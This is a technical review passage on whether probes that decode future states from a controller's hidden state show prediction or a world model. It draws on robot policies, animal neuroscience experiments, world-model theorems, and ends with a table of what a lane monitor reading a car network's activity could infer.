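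A network could give perfect answers for any $A$ by memorising every pair of inputs. The activity in the last hidden layer had no clear order when $A$ was small, but when $A$ was large it was ordered by $s+a$, so that neighbouring positions had similar activity. The $A$ needed for this ordering grew in proportion to $S$.

To explain the change, Ratzon and Barak examined the matrix that best maps the inputs to the outputs by least squares. They calculated how many directions it effectively uses when the positions form a ring instead of a row:

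$$\frac{S^3}{(2A+1)(S^2+2AS+S-4A^2-4A-1)}$$

With 100 positions, this number is 32 for $A=1$, about 4 for $A=10$ and 1.6 for $A=25$. They could not prove the formula for a row, but the number fell similarly there. In the row, the leading direction adds the position to the shift and accounts for more of the variance as $A$ grows. In deep networks, training tends to find solutions with few directions, so these networks learn the one that puts the positions in order.

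The last layer has to determine the position $s+a$ whether $A$ is small or large, because the output depends on it. The horizon changed only how the network arranged that information. A linear readout could miss this difference, since it can recover $s+a$ perfectly even from the raw inputs by giving each input unit the right weight. These networks do not control anything, and the theory ignores the passage of time, so it offers an explanation to test in robot policies but does not predict their error curves.

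In the robot policies, a target at a given time seems to make information about that time easier to read without removing information about other times. Kim and colleagues' policies retained the present joint angles while gaining information about the next 0.8 s. Imitation alone also produces some information about the future, as expected of a network that has to choose the coming movements. Training can't overcome the limits of the evidence available to the controller, which is why the blind robot's estimate lagged behind a target set in the future.

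No one has yet tested how the target's time affects the error curve in these policies. Kim and colleagues measured several horizons but trained for only one in each experiment, whereas Gu and colleagues varied the training time but measured success. To combine the two approaches, researchers could train otherwise identical policies with targets at, for example, 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 s, then plot each policy's advantage over an imitation-only policy at every horizon. If the peak moved with the target, the training objective would determine which time becomes easiest to read. If it stayed near the length of the policy's block of actions, the readouts would probably be detecting planned movements.

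## Results from animal brains and from networks compared with them

Animal brains are also learned controllers, and neuroscientists have long tested their timing by shifting a recording of neural activity against a recording of behaviour to find the lag at which the two fit best. Physiologists can estimate how long a signal takes to travel from the eyes or limbs to a brain area, and from there to the muscles, which makes this lag easier to interpret. For example, a neuron whose activity fits the movement at the same instant can't simply be relaying sensory input, which would arrive later.

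### Head-direction cells

A head-direction cell fires most when the animal faces a particular direction, whatever its location. Blair and Sharp reported in 1995 that some of these cells in the thalamus fire slightly before the head reaches their preferred direction. *Thalamus and claustrum control parallel layer 1 circuits in retrosplenial cortex* defines this lead, or anticipatory time interval, by how the cell's preferred direction shifts when the head turns. A cell with interval $A$ that prefers direction $\theta$ when the head is still fires most at $\theta - \omega A$ when the head turns at speed $\omega$.

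If a cell's activity leads the head's direction by 25 ms (an invented figure) and the head turns at 200° a second, the cell fires 5° before the head reaches the cell's preferred direction, whichever way the head is turning. The directions at which it fires most during clockwise and anticlockwise turns therefore lie 10° apart. Shifting the cell's activity 25 ms later brings them together.

An extrapolating decoder cannot produce this result. The cell's preferred direction with the head still serves as a fixed readout, and nobody refits it to match a later heading. But the lead doesn't require any information beyond the present state either. The same definition describes the cell as following not the true heading $\theta(t)$ but

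$$\theta_A(t) = \theta(t) + A\,\dot\theta(t)$$

which is the same kind of sum as the oscillator's position plus half its velocity. A cell that received the present heading and the present turning speed could compute it by addition. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes a likely route by which signals about turning speed reach these cells from the balance organs of the inner ear. The cells could also receive a copy of the command to turn. Rotating the animal passively, so that it issues no such command, helps to separate the two explanations.

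A cell that leads the head has different preferred directions during clockwise and anticlockwise turns, but so does a cell that fires late, with the difference opposite in sign. *Evidence for spatially-responsive neurons in the rostral thalamus* reports a difference in all 36 head-direction cells recorded in another part of the thalamus, the anteromedial nucleus, but no significant difference across the whole group. If every cell had led the head, the differences would all have had the same sign, so these cells give no evidence of a common lead.

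### Optimal lags in parietal cortex

Mulliken, Musallam and Andersen (2008), in *Forward estimation of movement state in posterior parietal cortex*, used known delays to work out what kind of signal a neuron carries. They recorded from posterior parietal cortex, which receives input from vision and the limbs and exchanges signals with motor areas. Two monkeys used a joystick to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target, and one of them also steered around an obstacle. The monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre throughout, so eye movements could not account for the results.

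For each neuron, the researchers calculated the mutual information between its firing rate and the cursor's direction of movement at lags from −120 to +120 ms, in steps of 30 ms. At positive lags, they compared the firing rate with a later direction. They called the lag with the highest mutual information the optimal lag time.

Feedback takes at least 30 ms to reach this area from the limbs and at least 90 ms from the eyes, so a neuron that relays feedback should have an optimal lag of −30 ms or earlier. A motor command takes at least 90 ms to move the cursor, so a neuron that issues commands should have an optimal lag of +90 ms or later. Mulliken and colleagues attributed lags between these limits to a forward model that receives a copy of recent commands.

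In the simple task, 220 neurons carried information about movement direction beyond what the target's direction provided, and their median optimal lag was 0 ms. In the obstacle task, 168 neurons did so, with a median lag of +30 ms. The interquartile range was 90 ms in both tasks, so the area also contained neurons whose activity best matched the past or future direction of movement. Neurons with lags between 0 and 60 ms carried more information at their peak than neurons with lags outside the limits for a forward estimate.

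Mulliken and colleagues suggest that the harder task requires an estimate further into the future. The evidence is weak. The two medians are one 30 ms step apart, and only one monkey performed the obstacle task, so part of the shift could be a difference between the animals.

#### What the lag leaves open

Natural movements are smooth, so a neuron whose firing fits the movement at one moment also fits it at nearby moments. Mulliken and colleagues therefore don't take the spread of information across lags as a sign that a neuron encodes a whole stretch of the path. Extrapolation doesn't explain the lag at which information peaks as easily, because refitting a decoder can rescale a single firing rate but can't extract a separate velocity from it.

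A peak near zero can arise without a forward model. Suppose a neuron adds a sensory signal about the direction 60 ms ago to a copy of a command for the direction 90 ms from now, with equal weights. If the cursor is turning at a steady rate, the average of those two directions is the direction 15 ms from now. The firing of many of these neurons follows a cosine of the direction, and the sum of two such cosines is a cosine of the average, so this neuron would have its peak at about 15 ms and would count as a forward estimate.

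*A Sensorimotor Model for Computing Intended Reach Trajectories* proposes instead that parietal cortex produces only the desired path, and that other areas compensate for the delays. If they compensate well, the hand follows the desired path on time, and parietal activity lines up with the movement even though parietal cortex does not estimate the hand's state. The same ambiguity would arise in a robot policy that stored its reference path, because good control makes the reference and the actual state almost identical. Pushing the arm off its path would make the two differ.

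The cursor also moved with the monkey's hand, so the neurons might have followed either one. *Modulation of sensory prediction error in Purkinje cells during visual feedback manipulations* separates the two by delaying the cursor. Purkinje cells are the output neurons of the cerebellum's cortex, and their activity has one component that leads the cursor's error and another that lags behind it. If the leading component comes from motor commands, it should stay tied to the hand and so lead the delayed cursor by more. If the lagging component comes from vision, it should still lag behind the cursor by the same amount of time.

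Unlike a single firing rate, decoding from many neurons at once can produce several signals with different timing. *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position* fitted separate weights to groups of visual and parietal neurons for each of a range of lags, up to 400 ms before and after an eye movement. Depending on the weights, the readout from the same neurons changed well before or well after the eye moved. Other brain areas could use any of these signals, but the readouts don't show which, if any, they use.

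### A lead that only reaches the present

A parietal neuron with an optimal lag of zero represents the present movement, 90 ms before the fastest visual feedback about it arrives. Its prediction only compensates for the sensory delay, as a Smith predictor does with a slow sensor. Calling such a neuron "predictive" accurately describes the computation, but misleadingly suggests that the neuron represents a future state.

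Work on fish that chase prey makes the same distinction in the steering rule itself. The simplest rule in *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* turns the fish in proportion to an old error:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = k\,\big[\theta(t-\tau) - h(t-\tau)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the fish's heading, $\theta$ is the direction of the prey, $k$ is a gain and $\tau$ is the delay. In the predictive version, the fish extrapolates the prey's motion and uses a forward model of its own motion to estimate both directions at the present time $t$, but no later. It then steers by the difference between them. This rule fitted the observed chases better than the uncorrected one.

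An experiment on people shows what may happen when the correction fails. In *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, participants were already moving one hand slowly when a cue told them to reach for a target. On some trials, a magnetic pulse disrupted the cerebellum, and the reaches started off at the wrong angle. The error was consistent with the brain having planned the reach from where the hand had been 138 ms earlier, 4 cm back along its path. That figure assumes that the whole error came from an outdated estimate of the hand's position. If so, the undisturbed cerebellum had been supplying about 138 ms of prediction, all of it used to estimate the hand's current position.

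An investigator studying an artificial controller therefore has to say what a lead is measured against. If the latest camera image is 0.2 s old, a readout from the steering network that runs 0.2 s ahead of that image gives the car's present position, not a future one. This is easy to overlook because logs often record when each image arrived, not when the camera took it. The investigator can also adapt the delayed-cursor design by adding 0.1 s to the camera's delay without retraining the network. A network with a built-in correction of 0.2 s would then give the car's position 0.1 s ago, while one that could tell how old its images were might adjust its correction.

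### Monkeys chasing prey

Animals sometimes aim further ahead than the delay requires. Three macaques used a joystick to chase a coloured square that fled from them and from the walls of the screen. The investigators fitted a model in which the monkey steers towards the prey's future position, extrapolated from its present position, velocity and acceleration. In the best fits, the monkeys aimed 733 to 800 ms ahead of the prey. A delay of 200 to 300 ms is too short to explain this, and correcting for a sensory delay would in any case have aimed the monkey only at the prey's present position.

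A controller that adds a multiple of the prey's velocity to its position would also aim ahead, so aiming ahead doesn't show that the brain represents the point being aimed at. The investigators therefore recorded from 150 neurons in two of the monkeys, in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain. They modeled each neuron's firing from the prey's present position, velocity and acceleration. Adding the prey's position 833 ms later improved the model for 37 neurons, or about a quarter.

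This is the gain over the present state, which most studies of artificial agents did not measure. It rules out simple extrapolation from the prey's present position. Gaze doesn't explain the gain either, because the monkeys' eyes trailed the prey by about 80 ms.

However, the model added up a separate contribution from each variable, so including the future position could improve it without providing any extra information. For example, a neuron might fire when the prey is about to reach the middle of the screen, either from the left while moving right or from the right while moving left. No sum of a position effect and a velocity effect can describe that pattern, so including the future position would improve the model even though the neuron's firing depends only on the prey's present position and velocity. As with the bouncing ball, the gain would reflect a nonlinear computation.

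The monkey's own plans may also provide information about the prey's future, because the prey reacts to its pursuer and its next move depends partly on where the monkey is about to steer. *Multicentric tracking of multiple agents by anterior cingulate cortex* (Yoo, Tu and Hayden, 2021) found that the same area encodes the positions and velocities of the monkey's avatar and of a predator, as well as those of the prey. A full baseline for the prey's future would include the avatar's position and velocity and the current joystick command.

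More neurons showed a gain at 833 ms than at any other interval tested between 0 and 1,333 ms, and 833 ms is close to how far ahead the monkeys aimed. The match is suggestive, but a gain from any source would tend to be largest at an intermediate interval. At 0 ms the future position is the present one, so the gain has to be zero. At long intervals the prey has turned several times, and its position is only weakly related to the neuron's present activity.

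### Networks that intercept a hidden ball

Unlike these experiments, *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables* (Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri, 2022) compares a brain with artificial networks trained on the same task, a version of the video game Pong. A ball crosses the screen, sometimes bouncing once off the top or bottom wall, and the player moves a paddle up or down to meet it at the far side. The ball is visible for about 1.2 s, then passes behind a barrier for the remaining 0.9 s.

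A player could imagine the hidden ball's movement, or could calculate the end point from the ball's visible motion without tracking its hidden path. The two strategies can reach the same accuracy, so Rajalingham and colleagues looked at the pattern of errors across 200 paths. Twelve people and two monkeys found the same paths difficult. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the monkeys scored 0.89 against the human average, compared with 0.95 for a separate pair of people.

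The researchers then trained several hundred small recurrent networks, most with 10 or 20 units. All learned to put the paddle in the right place at the end. Some were trained only to do this, while others also had to output the ball's position while it was visible. Two other types had to output the position while the ball was hidden too, using either the same output or a separate one. No network received any data on how people or monkeys played.

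Networks of the last two types made the most human-like errors. To compare all the networks on one scale, the researchers fitted each with a linear readout of the hidden ball's present position. The accuracy of this readout explained 36% of the variation in how closely the networks' errors matched those of people, and 39% for monkeys. The networks' performance at the game explained about 1% or less.

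Training a network to follow a slowly moving ball also makes its activity smoother, and this smoothness might have caused the closer match to people. To check, the researchers trained networks to play with smooth activity but without tracking the ball. These networks matched people better than networks trained only on the end point, but not as well as those that tracked the ball.

Linear probes also decoded the ball's velocity better from tracking networks while the ball was hidden, although these networks were trained only to track its position. Without input, a network needs the velocity to keep updating the ball's position. Its hidden state then contains the ball's full present state, from which a sufficiently flexible probe could calculate the end point.

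### The same task in monkey cortex

In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025) recorded 1,889 neurons in two monkeys as the animals intercepted balls on 79 of these paths. Earlier work had found signs that the brain follows hidden objects. Some parietal neurons, for example, stay active while a moving target is out of sight, according to the review *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture*. The new recordings made it possible to test whether a population of neurons encodes the ball's position from moment to moment.

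A linear readout with fixed weights recovered the ball's position both before and after it disappeared. On paths left out of the fitting, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the true horizontal position and 0.83 with the vertical one. The ball always moves to the right, so a neural clock could account for much of the horizontal correlation. The vertical position is a better test, because a linear readout can't compute it by multiplying a remembered velocity by the elapsed time. The correlations stayed above 0.6 after the researchers removed what the time, the monkey's gaze or its hand movements could explain.

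The decoder is therefore unlikely to be extrapolating from the last glimpse of the ball. But the researchers fitted the readout to the ball's position at the same instant, so the activity might match the ball's position 100 ms earlier or later even better. Plotting the fixed readout's error against the horizon would show whether it does, though only roughly, since the researchers averaged the activity over repeated trials and counted spikes in 50 ms bins.

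They also measured how closely the geometry of each network's activity resembled that of the monkeys' neurons while the ball was hidden. Again, the networks trained to track the hidden ball matched best. Across all networks, the accuracy of the tracking readout explained 52% of the variation in this match. Skill can't explain the closer match, because the tracking networks played slightly worse. They missed by 2.0° to 2.3° of visual angle on average, compared with 1.7° for networks trained only on the end point and about 0.9° for the monkeys.

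#### An early signal of the end point

The monkeys' neurons also carried information about the future that the networks lacked. From about 250 ms after the ball started to move, a fixed linear readout of their activity could estimate where the ball would meet the paddle, often more than a second before it did. In every type of network, this estimate improved only gradually as the ball approached.

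Rajalingham and colleagues tested whether the decoder was making the forecast. They first decoded the ball's present position from the neurons, then used only that position to predict the end point. This prediction was slower and less accurate than decoding the end point directly. Adding the decoded velocity made it almost as good as the direct one, and they advise caution about the small remaining difference.

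That difference is weak evidence of a stored end point. If the ball is at height $y$ and a distance $d$ from the paddle's side of the screen, and doesn't bounce, it will arrive at

$$y + d\,\frac{v_y}{v_x}$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its horizontal and vertical speeds. This is not a linear function of position and velocity. Neurons that encoded the angle of the ball's path, which depends on the ratio of the two speeds, would help a linear readout to find the end point while describing only the present. It would also explain why the difference was just as large on paths without a bounce, where the researchers had expected it to shrink.

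Errors in the early neural estimate of the ball's end point correlated with the monkeys' later paddle errors, but errors in the estimate of the ball's height when it disappeared did not. This suggests that the end-point signal matters for the interception. However, misjudging the ball's velocity could produce a similar pattern, because it would shift both the decoded end point and the paddle, and it would shift the end point more than the height at disappearance.

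Training may explain why the networks showed no early representation of the end point. Their paddle output was scored only at the start and at the moment of interception, so training didn't require them to compute the end point sooner. The comparison therefore supports tracking over the alternatives that the researchers trained, but it doesn't include a network that both tracks the ball and represents its end point early. An experimenter could test for a stored end point in the monkeys by signalling, while the ball is in view, that one of the hidden walls has moved. This would change where the ball bounces and the height at which it arrives, but not its present position or velocity.

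## What a decoded future says about an internal world model

A steering network can accurately predict where the car will be in three seconds without being able to predict what would happen if it steered differently. Finding that future position in the network's hidden state therefore doesn't show that the network has a model of the world, even if an investigator has ruled out extrapolation by the probe.

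*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the meaning of "world model" as "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists several things the term can refer to, such as video generators, learned simulators, and networks that predict observations and actions together. Here it means an internal model of how the environment changes, including under actions the controller does not take.

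### Forecasting without a world model

A probe may be able to decode the future from a controller's hidden state for any of three reasons. The hidden state may hold only the present state, from which the probe extrapolates. It may hold a forecast of what will happen if the controller behaves as it usually does. Or it may hold a prediction made by a world model, which could also predict the outcomes of other actions.

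The car's sideways offset shows how a forecast can exist without a world model. Suppose that the offset follows the earlier rule, $x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + u_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, and that a trained network always sends the command $u_t = -0.45\,x_t$. Substituting this command gives

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

If the network has a built-in output that predicts the next offset, that output only has to halve the present offset. No forecast could be more accurate while the network keeps steering this way. But very different internal models of steering lead to the same forecast, as the table shows for a car that is 1 m off centre.

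| Rule for the next offset | Forecast with the usual command | Forecast with the wheel straight |
|---|---|---|
| $0.95x + u$ (true) | 0.50 m | 0.95 m |
| $0.5x$ (steering has no effect) | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| $1.4x + 2u$ (steering is twice as strong) | 0.50 m | 1.40 m |

The rules fit data from this policy equally well, because the command is always the same multiple of the offset. A network trained to imitate a driver who steered this way might therefore never see data that distinguishes the rules. If the network had instead learned by trial and error, it would have tried other commands, but it may not have retained what it learned from them.

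Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can be in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. Their example environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading of it. If each reading is wrong 20% of the time, one reading of 1 after a reset makes it 80% likely that the bit is 1. Two such readings make it 94% likely, three make it 98% likely, and each further reading of 1 raises the probability again. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states. But the agent in the example never leaves the bit alone more than twice before resetting it, and five states are enough to predict everything it will do and observe. A small hidden state that forecasts perfectly may therefore only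 model what happens when the agent follows its usual routine.

To find out whether the forecast covers more than the controller's usual behaviour, the investigator has to test an action that the controller would not have taken. When the car is 1 m off centre, the investigator overrides the network's command to keep the wheel straight for one step, and records the straight-wheel command as the last action in the network's input. The investigator then reads the built-in forecast before the next observation arrives. The correct forecast is 0.95 m. If it stays at 0.50 m, it covers only the usual behaviour.

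The network itself has to produce the forecast, because a probe fitted on runs with varied commands would learn the effect of steering from the logged data. Editing the hidden state shows whether a controller uses a forecast, but not whether the forecast would change correctly with the action.

Few studies of trained controllers have come close to such a test. One was the cart-pole experiment in which a new policy, trained entirely inside a learned model, balanced the real pole. But even a badly wrong model can produce a working controller, so this result doesn't show that the model was accurate.

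### Theorems about models in good controllers

Researchers in several fields have cited theorems as proof that every good controller must contain a world model, but the theorems use different definitions of "model", and most of these require much less than a world model. If every good controller did have to contain a world model, the test would be unnecessary.

#### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani explains what they proved. A system $S$ and a regulator $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$, and the regulator is good if it makes $Z$ as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. They proved that the simplest good regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and by "model"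 they mean only such a function.

A function can assign the same value to every state. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a good regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's location, but the putter doesn't model anything.

The proof also shows only that some good regulator is a model in the weak sense, which is less than the claim that every good regulator is one. For a given state of the system, a good regulator may have several responses that lead to the same outcome, and the proof chooses one of them for each state to make the regulator a function of the state. The theorem doesn't involve a sequence of moments, so it has no bearing on whether a controller represents the present or the future.

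#### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a more rigorous result that control theorists developed in the 1970s, does involve time. It concerns a controller that protects a machine from an outside disturbance. For example, if a road's surface tilts left and right in a regular wave, a controller that keeps the car exactly centred receives no error signal but still has to counter the tilt, so it must generate the wave itself.

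The version that Thobani examines makes four assumptions:

- The state of the disturbance determines the states of the machine and the controller.
- The controller's states over time reveal how the disturbance started.
- Control eventually becomes perfect.
- Once control is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

Each state of the disturbance therefore has its own matching controller state, and the two sequences advance together. "Model" refers to this match. The matching states occur at the same time, so the principle does not require the controller to represent anything in advance. The controller's actions do not affect the disturbance, so the match contains no information about what other actions would do.

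#### A theorem for embodied agents

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, need fewer assumptions because they change what counts as a model. Their agent and environment are deterministic and move in discrete steps, and the agent may see only part of the environment. Let $x$ be the agent's internal state and $y$ the environment's state. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of pairs $(x, y)$, all of them acceptable, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then attribute to the agent, in each internal state, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

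$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}$$

For example, a thermostat's "on" state might occur only when the room is between 19 and 22 °C, and its "off" state only between 21 and 25 °C. An observer could treat these ranges as the thermostat's two possible beliefs about the temperature.

Under the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that change consistently with its actions and sensor readings and always imply that the situation is acceptable. These beliefs concern the present state, and the environment's dynamics matter only for updating them from one step to the next. The beliefs need to be consistent only with the action the agent takes in each internal state, so they would still qualify if the environment responded differently to actions the agent never takes. The theorem therefore does not distinguish a model of the agent's usual course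 from a world model.

#### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about world models in the strict sense, meaning estimates of $P$, the probability of each next state given each state and action. They distinguish such a model from a representation of the present state alone.

The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success at every goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities never change.

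The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot's push tips a box over with an unknown probability. An investigator can set this goal: either raise the left arm and then tip the box in at most $k$ of 100 pushes, or raise the right arm and then tip it in more than $k$. A capable agent chooses the likelier alternative. If it raises the right arm for every $k$ below 80 and the left arm from 80 upwards, the probability is about 0.8. The first movement reveals the answer, so the robot never has to make the 100 pushes. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

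$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.19 when the agent can handle 11 subgoals and 0.06 when it can handle 101. Richens and colleagues report that their method also recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the condition on success. They also prove that no useful model can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals it must reach in a single step, because such an agent can choose the best action without representing how likely that action is to succeed.

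*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state. For random choices, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise. It would succeed half the time whatever the true probability, which is at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about that probability.

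A one-step model can be chained into forecasts at any horizon. But the investigator recovers this model from the agent's choices, not from its internal activity, so the theorem does not imply that a probe would find a future state in the hidden state at any particular moment. The knowledge could lie in the weights and affect the activity only when a goal requires it. Failing to decode the future therefore does not show that an agent lacks a world model.

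Most of the agents and networks in the preceding sections pursue one fixed goal, so the theorem does not apply to them. Like the theorem on delayed feedback, it depends on the variety of tasks. Robot policies that follow written instructions come closer to meeting its conditions, but nobody has shown that they handle long chains of subgoals at the required success rate.

| Result | What "model" means | Main assumptions | What it implies about time |
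|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | The regulator's state is a function of the system's state | The simplest regulator that minimises the outcome's entropy | Nothing |
| Internal model principle | Controller states match disturbance states one to one and advance with them | Perfect control, after which the controller runs without outside input | The match is with the present |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs to the agent | Deterministic, discrete steps; the agent and environment stay in an acceptable set | The beliefs concern the present |
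| Richens and colleagues | Approximate probabilities for each action's next state | Success at many goals with several steps; full observation | One step ahead, for any action, but not located in the hidden state |

### The triviality objection

Thobani objects that the internal model principle's definition of a model also fits objects that plainly have none, such as a bicycle's suspension spring. The height of the ground determines the spring's length, so under suitable assumptions the spring's states match those of the terrain. But the spring reflects only the ground pressing on it at that moment, and nobody could run it separately to predict the terrain ahead.

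Even a rock on a beach, Thobani's second example, can keep matching a disturbance after losing contact with it, so requiring this of a controller does not solve the problem. The waves alternate between high and low. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and it stays where it lands. The rock's radioactive emissions follow a reliable pattern, so they serve as a kind of clock. The height of every later wave can be worked out from the rock's location and this clock, so one can group the rock's states to match the waves exactly.

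This grouping plays the same role as an unlimited probe. A probe with access to the rock's location and clock could output the present wave and the wave an hour from now with equal accuracy. The rock would then pass a test of long-range prediction even though it computes nothing. Thobani concludes that a model has to make predictions that a controller can use to guide its actions.

Virgo and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by accepting that some models are trivial. Under their definition, a doorstop that holds a door open counts as a good regulator. It has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. The theorem can therefore cover both, but having a model in this sense is no achievement. They leave open how to measure where a system lies between the two.

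The objection applies less to the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because its extraction method relies on an agent's choices between goals, and a rock makes none. The method is also the same for every agent and needs no prior knowledge of the environment's probabilities, whereas grouping the rock's states requires knowing the waves. However, a giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. The table would contain the information in a world model without computing any predictions. Determining what a hidden state represents requires evidence about the agent's internal mechanism, which the theorem cannot provide.

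### Accurate forecasts that fail on new actions

Two studies from 2026 show that decoding, forecasting and answering questions about new actions do not always succeed together. Both examined networks trained to predict an environment, which should be more likely to contain a world model than controllers trained to act in it.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, simulated a robot finger that pushes objects on a flat surface. The objects look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness, so a network can learn these properties only from how the objects move and feel. The researchers compared three networks: a baseline, one with extra training targets designed to reveal the properties, and one that received the true values as inputs. Each network forecast what would follow from the recorded actions, and how much further an object at rest would move with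 a push than without one. The table gives the results for mass.

| Measure | Baseline | Extra targets | True values supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear readout of mass | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Effect of mass on forecasts for recorded actions (1 = correct) | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Effect of mass on the forecast result of a push (1 = correct) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Error in the forecast result of a push (0 = exact, 1 = no better than predicting no effect) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

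The extra targets made mass much easier to decode, but the error for the push rose slightly. In the last column, where the true mass was supplied, forecasts for recorded actions depended on mass almost exactly as they should, yet the error for the push was barely below the baseline's. Someone who checked only the readout and those forecasts would have expected this network to have a much lower push error.

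For drag, decoding accuracy and forecast accuracy did not go together. One network's forecasts of how far an object would glide fell with drag at almost exactly the right rate, although drag was hard to decode from its activity during contact. In the network with extra targets, drag could be decoded almost perfectly while objects were gliding, but the network predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

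Tan and colleagues froze the network that had extra targets and trained a new output stage on top of it, which also received the current positions and velocities. The error for the push was 0.34 when they trained this stage to predict future hidden states, and 0.19 when they trained it on the difference that the push makes. The information was therefore available, but ordinary training to predict the future had not taught the network to use it to predict the push's effect. The networks are small and the world has two dimensions, so larger networks may do better without such help.

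In Zhou (2026), *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*, a network's forecast lost information about a goal that a later decision needed. A cue early in a grid game indicated the hidden goal, and the network then predicted up to 20 steps ahead without further observations. Its predicted observations stayed accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.01, but the accuracy of a linear readout of the goal fell from 95% after one step to 42% after 20. A planner that used the predicted states made the wrong final choice 5% of the time at first and 55% by the end.

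The observations after the cue hardly depend on the goal, so a network that has forgotten the goal can still predict them well. The linear readout of the goal fell, and the planner's errors suggest that the goal was no longer usable, rather than just stored in a form that a linear readout misses. Zhou also trained a network to represent situations differently if they would respond differently to simulated tests. Its goal readout stayed above 80%, and it made wrong choices less than 10% of the time. That training required privileged access to the simulator, which a designer of real robots would not have.

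### The gradient of future cost

A hidden state can also concern the future without describing any future state. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose that the memory of a recurrent controller plays the role of the *co-state*, a quantity from optimal control theory. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest cost still to come from state $x$. The co-state is its gradient,

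$$\lambda = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}$$

which measures how much a small change in the present state would add to the future cost. In the problems they consider, the controller can choose the best action from the co-state and the way its commands affect the state.

Lee's steering exercise, in which a penalty with weight $s$ falls on whatever offset remains at a deadline, gives a concrete case. If effort has a price of 1 and both costs are half the square of the quantity, the co-state for an offset $x$ with $T$ seconds left is

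$$\lambda = \frac{s\,x}{1+sT}$$

which is the offset multiplied by the optimal gain. The best command is $-\lambda$.

Someone using a probe could easily mistake the co-state for a predicted position. If nothing disturbs the car, its offset at the deadline will be $x/(1+sT)$. When $s=1$, this equals the co-state, so a probe could perfectly decode the future position from a hidden state that held only the co-state.

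Changing the penalty distinguishes the predicted final offset from the co-state, provided that the network receives the penalty as an input. Suppose the car is 1 m off centre with one second left, and the investigator raises the penalty $s$ from 1 to 4. The network will steer harder, so the predicted final offset falls from 0.5 to 0.2 m. The co-state rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because the penalty on each remaining centimetre is now larger. More generally, an investigator can vary the penalty on an outcome and check whether the supposed forecast changes with the outcome or with its penalty.

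So far there is little evidence that networks learn co-states without being trained to. Leeftink and colleagues trained six types of recurrent network to bring an oscillating system to rest from partial readings, and computed the optimal co-states separately. A linear function of the true state already predicted the optimal co-state with an R² of 0.87, so only a higher score from the hidden state would suggest that a network stored more than the state. The researchers recomputed this baseline for the states each network visited. With ordinary reward training, one type of network clearly exceeded it. Five of the six did so after the researchers added a training term that pushed the hidden state towards an estimate of the co-state.

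Even a score above this linear baseline is not conclusive, because other nonlinear functions of the present state could also beat it. The added training term improved average reward on two simulated humanoid walking tasks, which suggests storing the co-state is useful, even if networks do not usually learn to store it in a readable form.

Leeftink and colleagues describe the belief and co-state accounts as "nested rather than opposed", because the co-state is a function of the belief. For a linear-quadratic controller that runs indefinitely, the co-state is the state estimate multiplied by a fixed matrix. If that matrix is invertible and either quantity can be decoded linearly from the hidden state, so can the other, and both accounts describe the same hidden state.

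### What a monitor could infer

Suppose an operator wants to monitor a deployed car by reading its network's hidden state and raising an alarm when the decoded position leaves the lane. The table shows what the operator could infer from each kind of readout. Its entries are based on the results and arguments above, not on a trial of such a monitor.

| Readout | Reasonable inference | Unsafe inference |
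|---|---|---|
| Present state, from a probe | The network has this information | The network uses it |
| Future state, from a probe | Where the car will probably go if everything behaves as it did in the log | The network expects to go there |
| Planned actions, confirmed by edits | What the network is set to do | The network has computed the consequences |
| Built-in forecast | What the network predicts under its usual behaviour | What would happen after an emergency stop |
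| Correct answers about actions not taken | The network can compare options like those in the test | It can compare unfamiliar options, or will choose the safe one |
| Co-state | How much a change in the present state would matter to the network's objective | Where the car is going |

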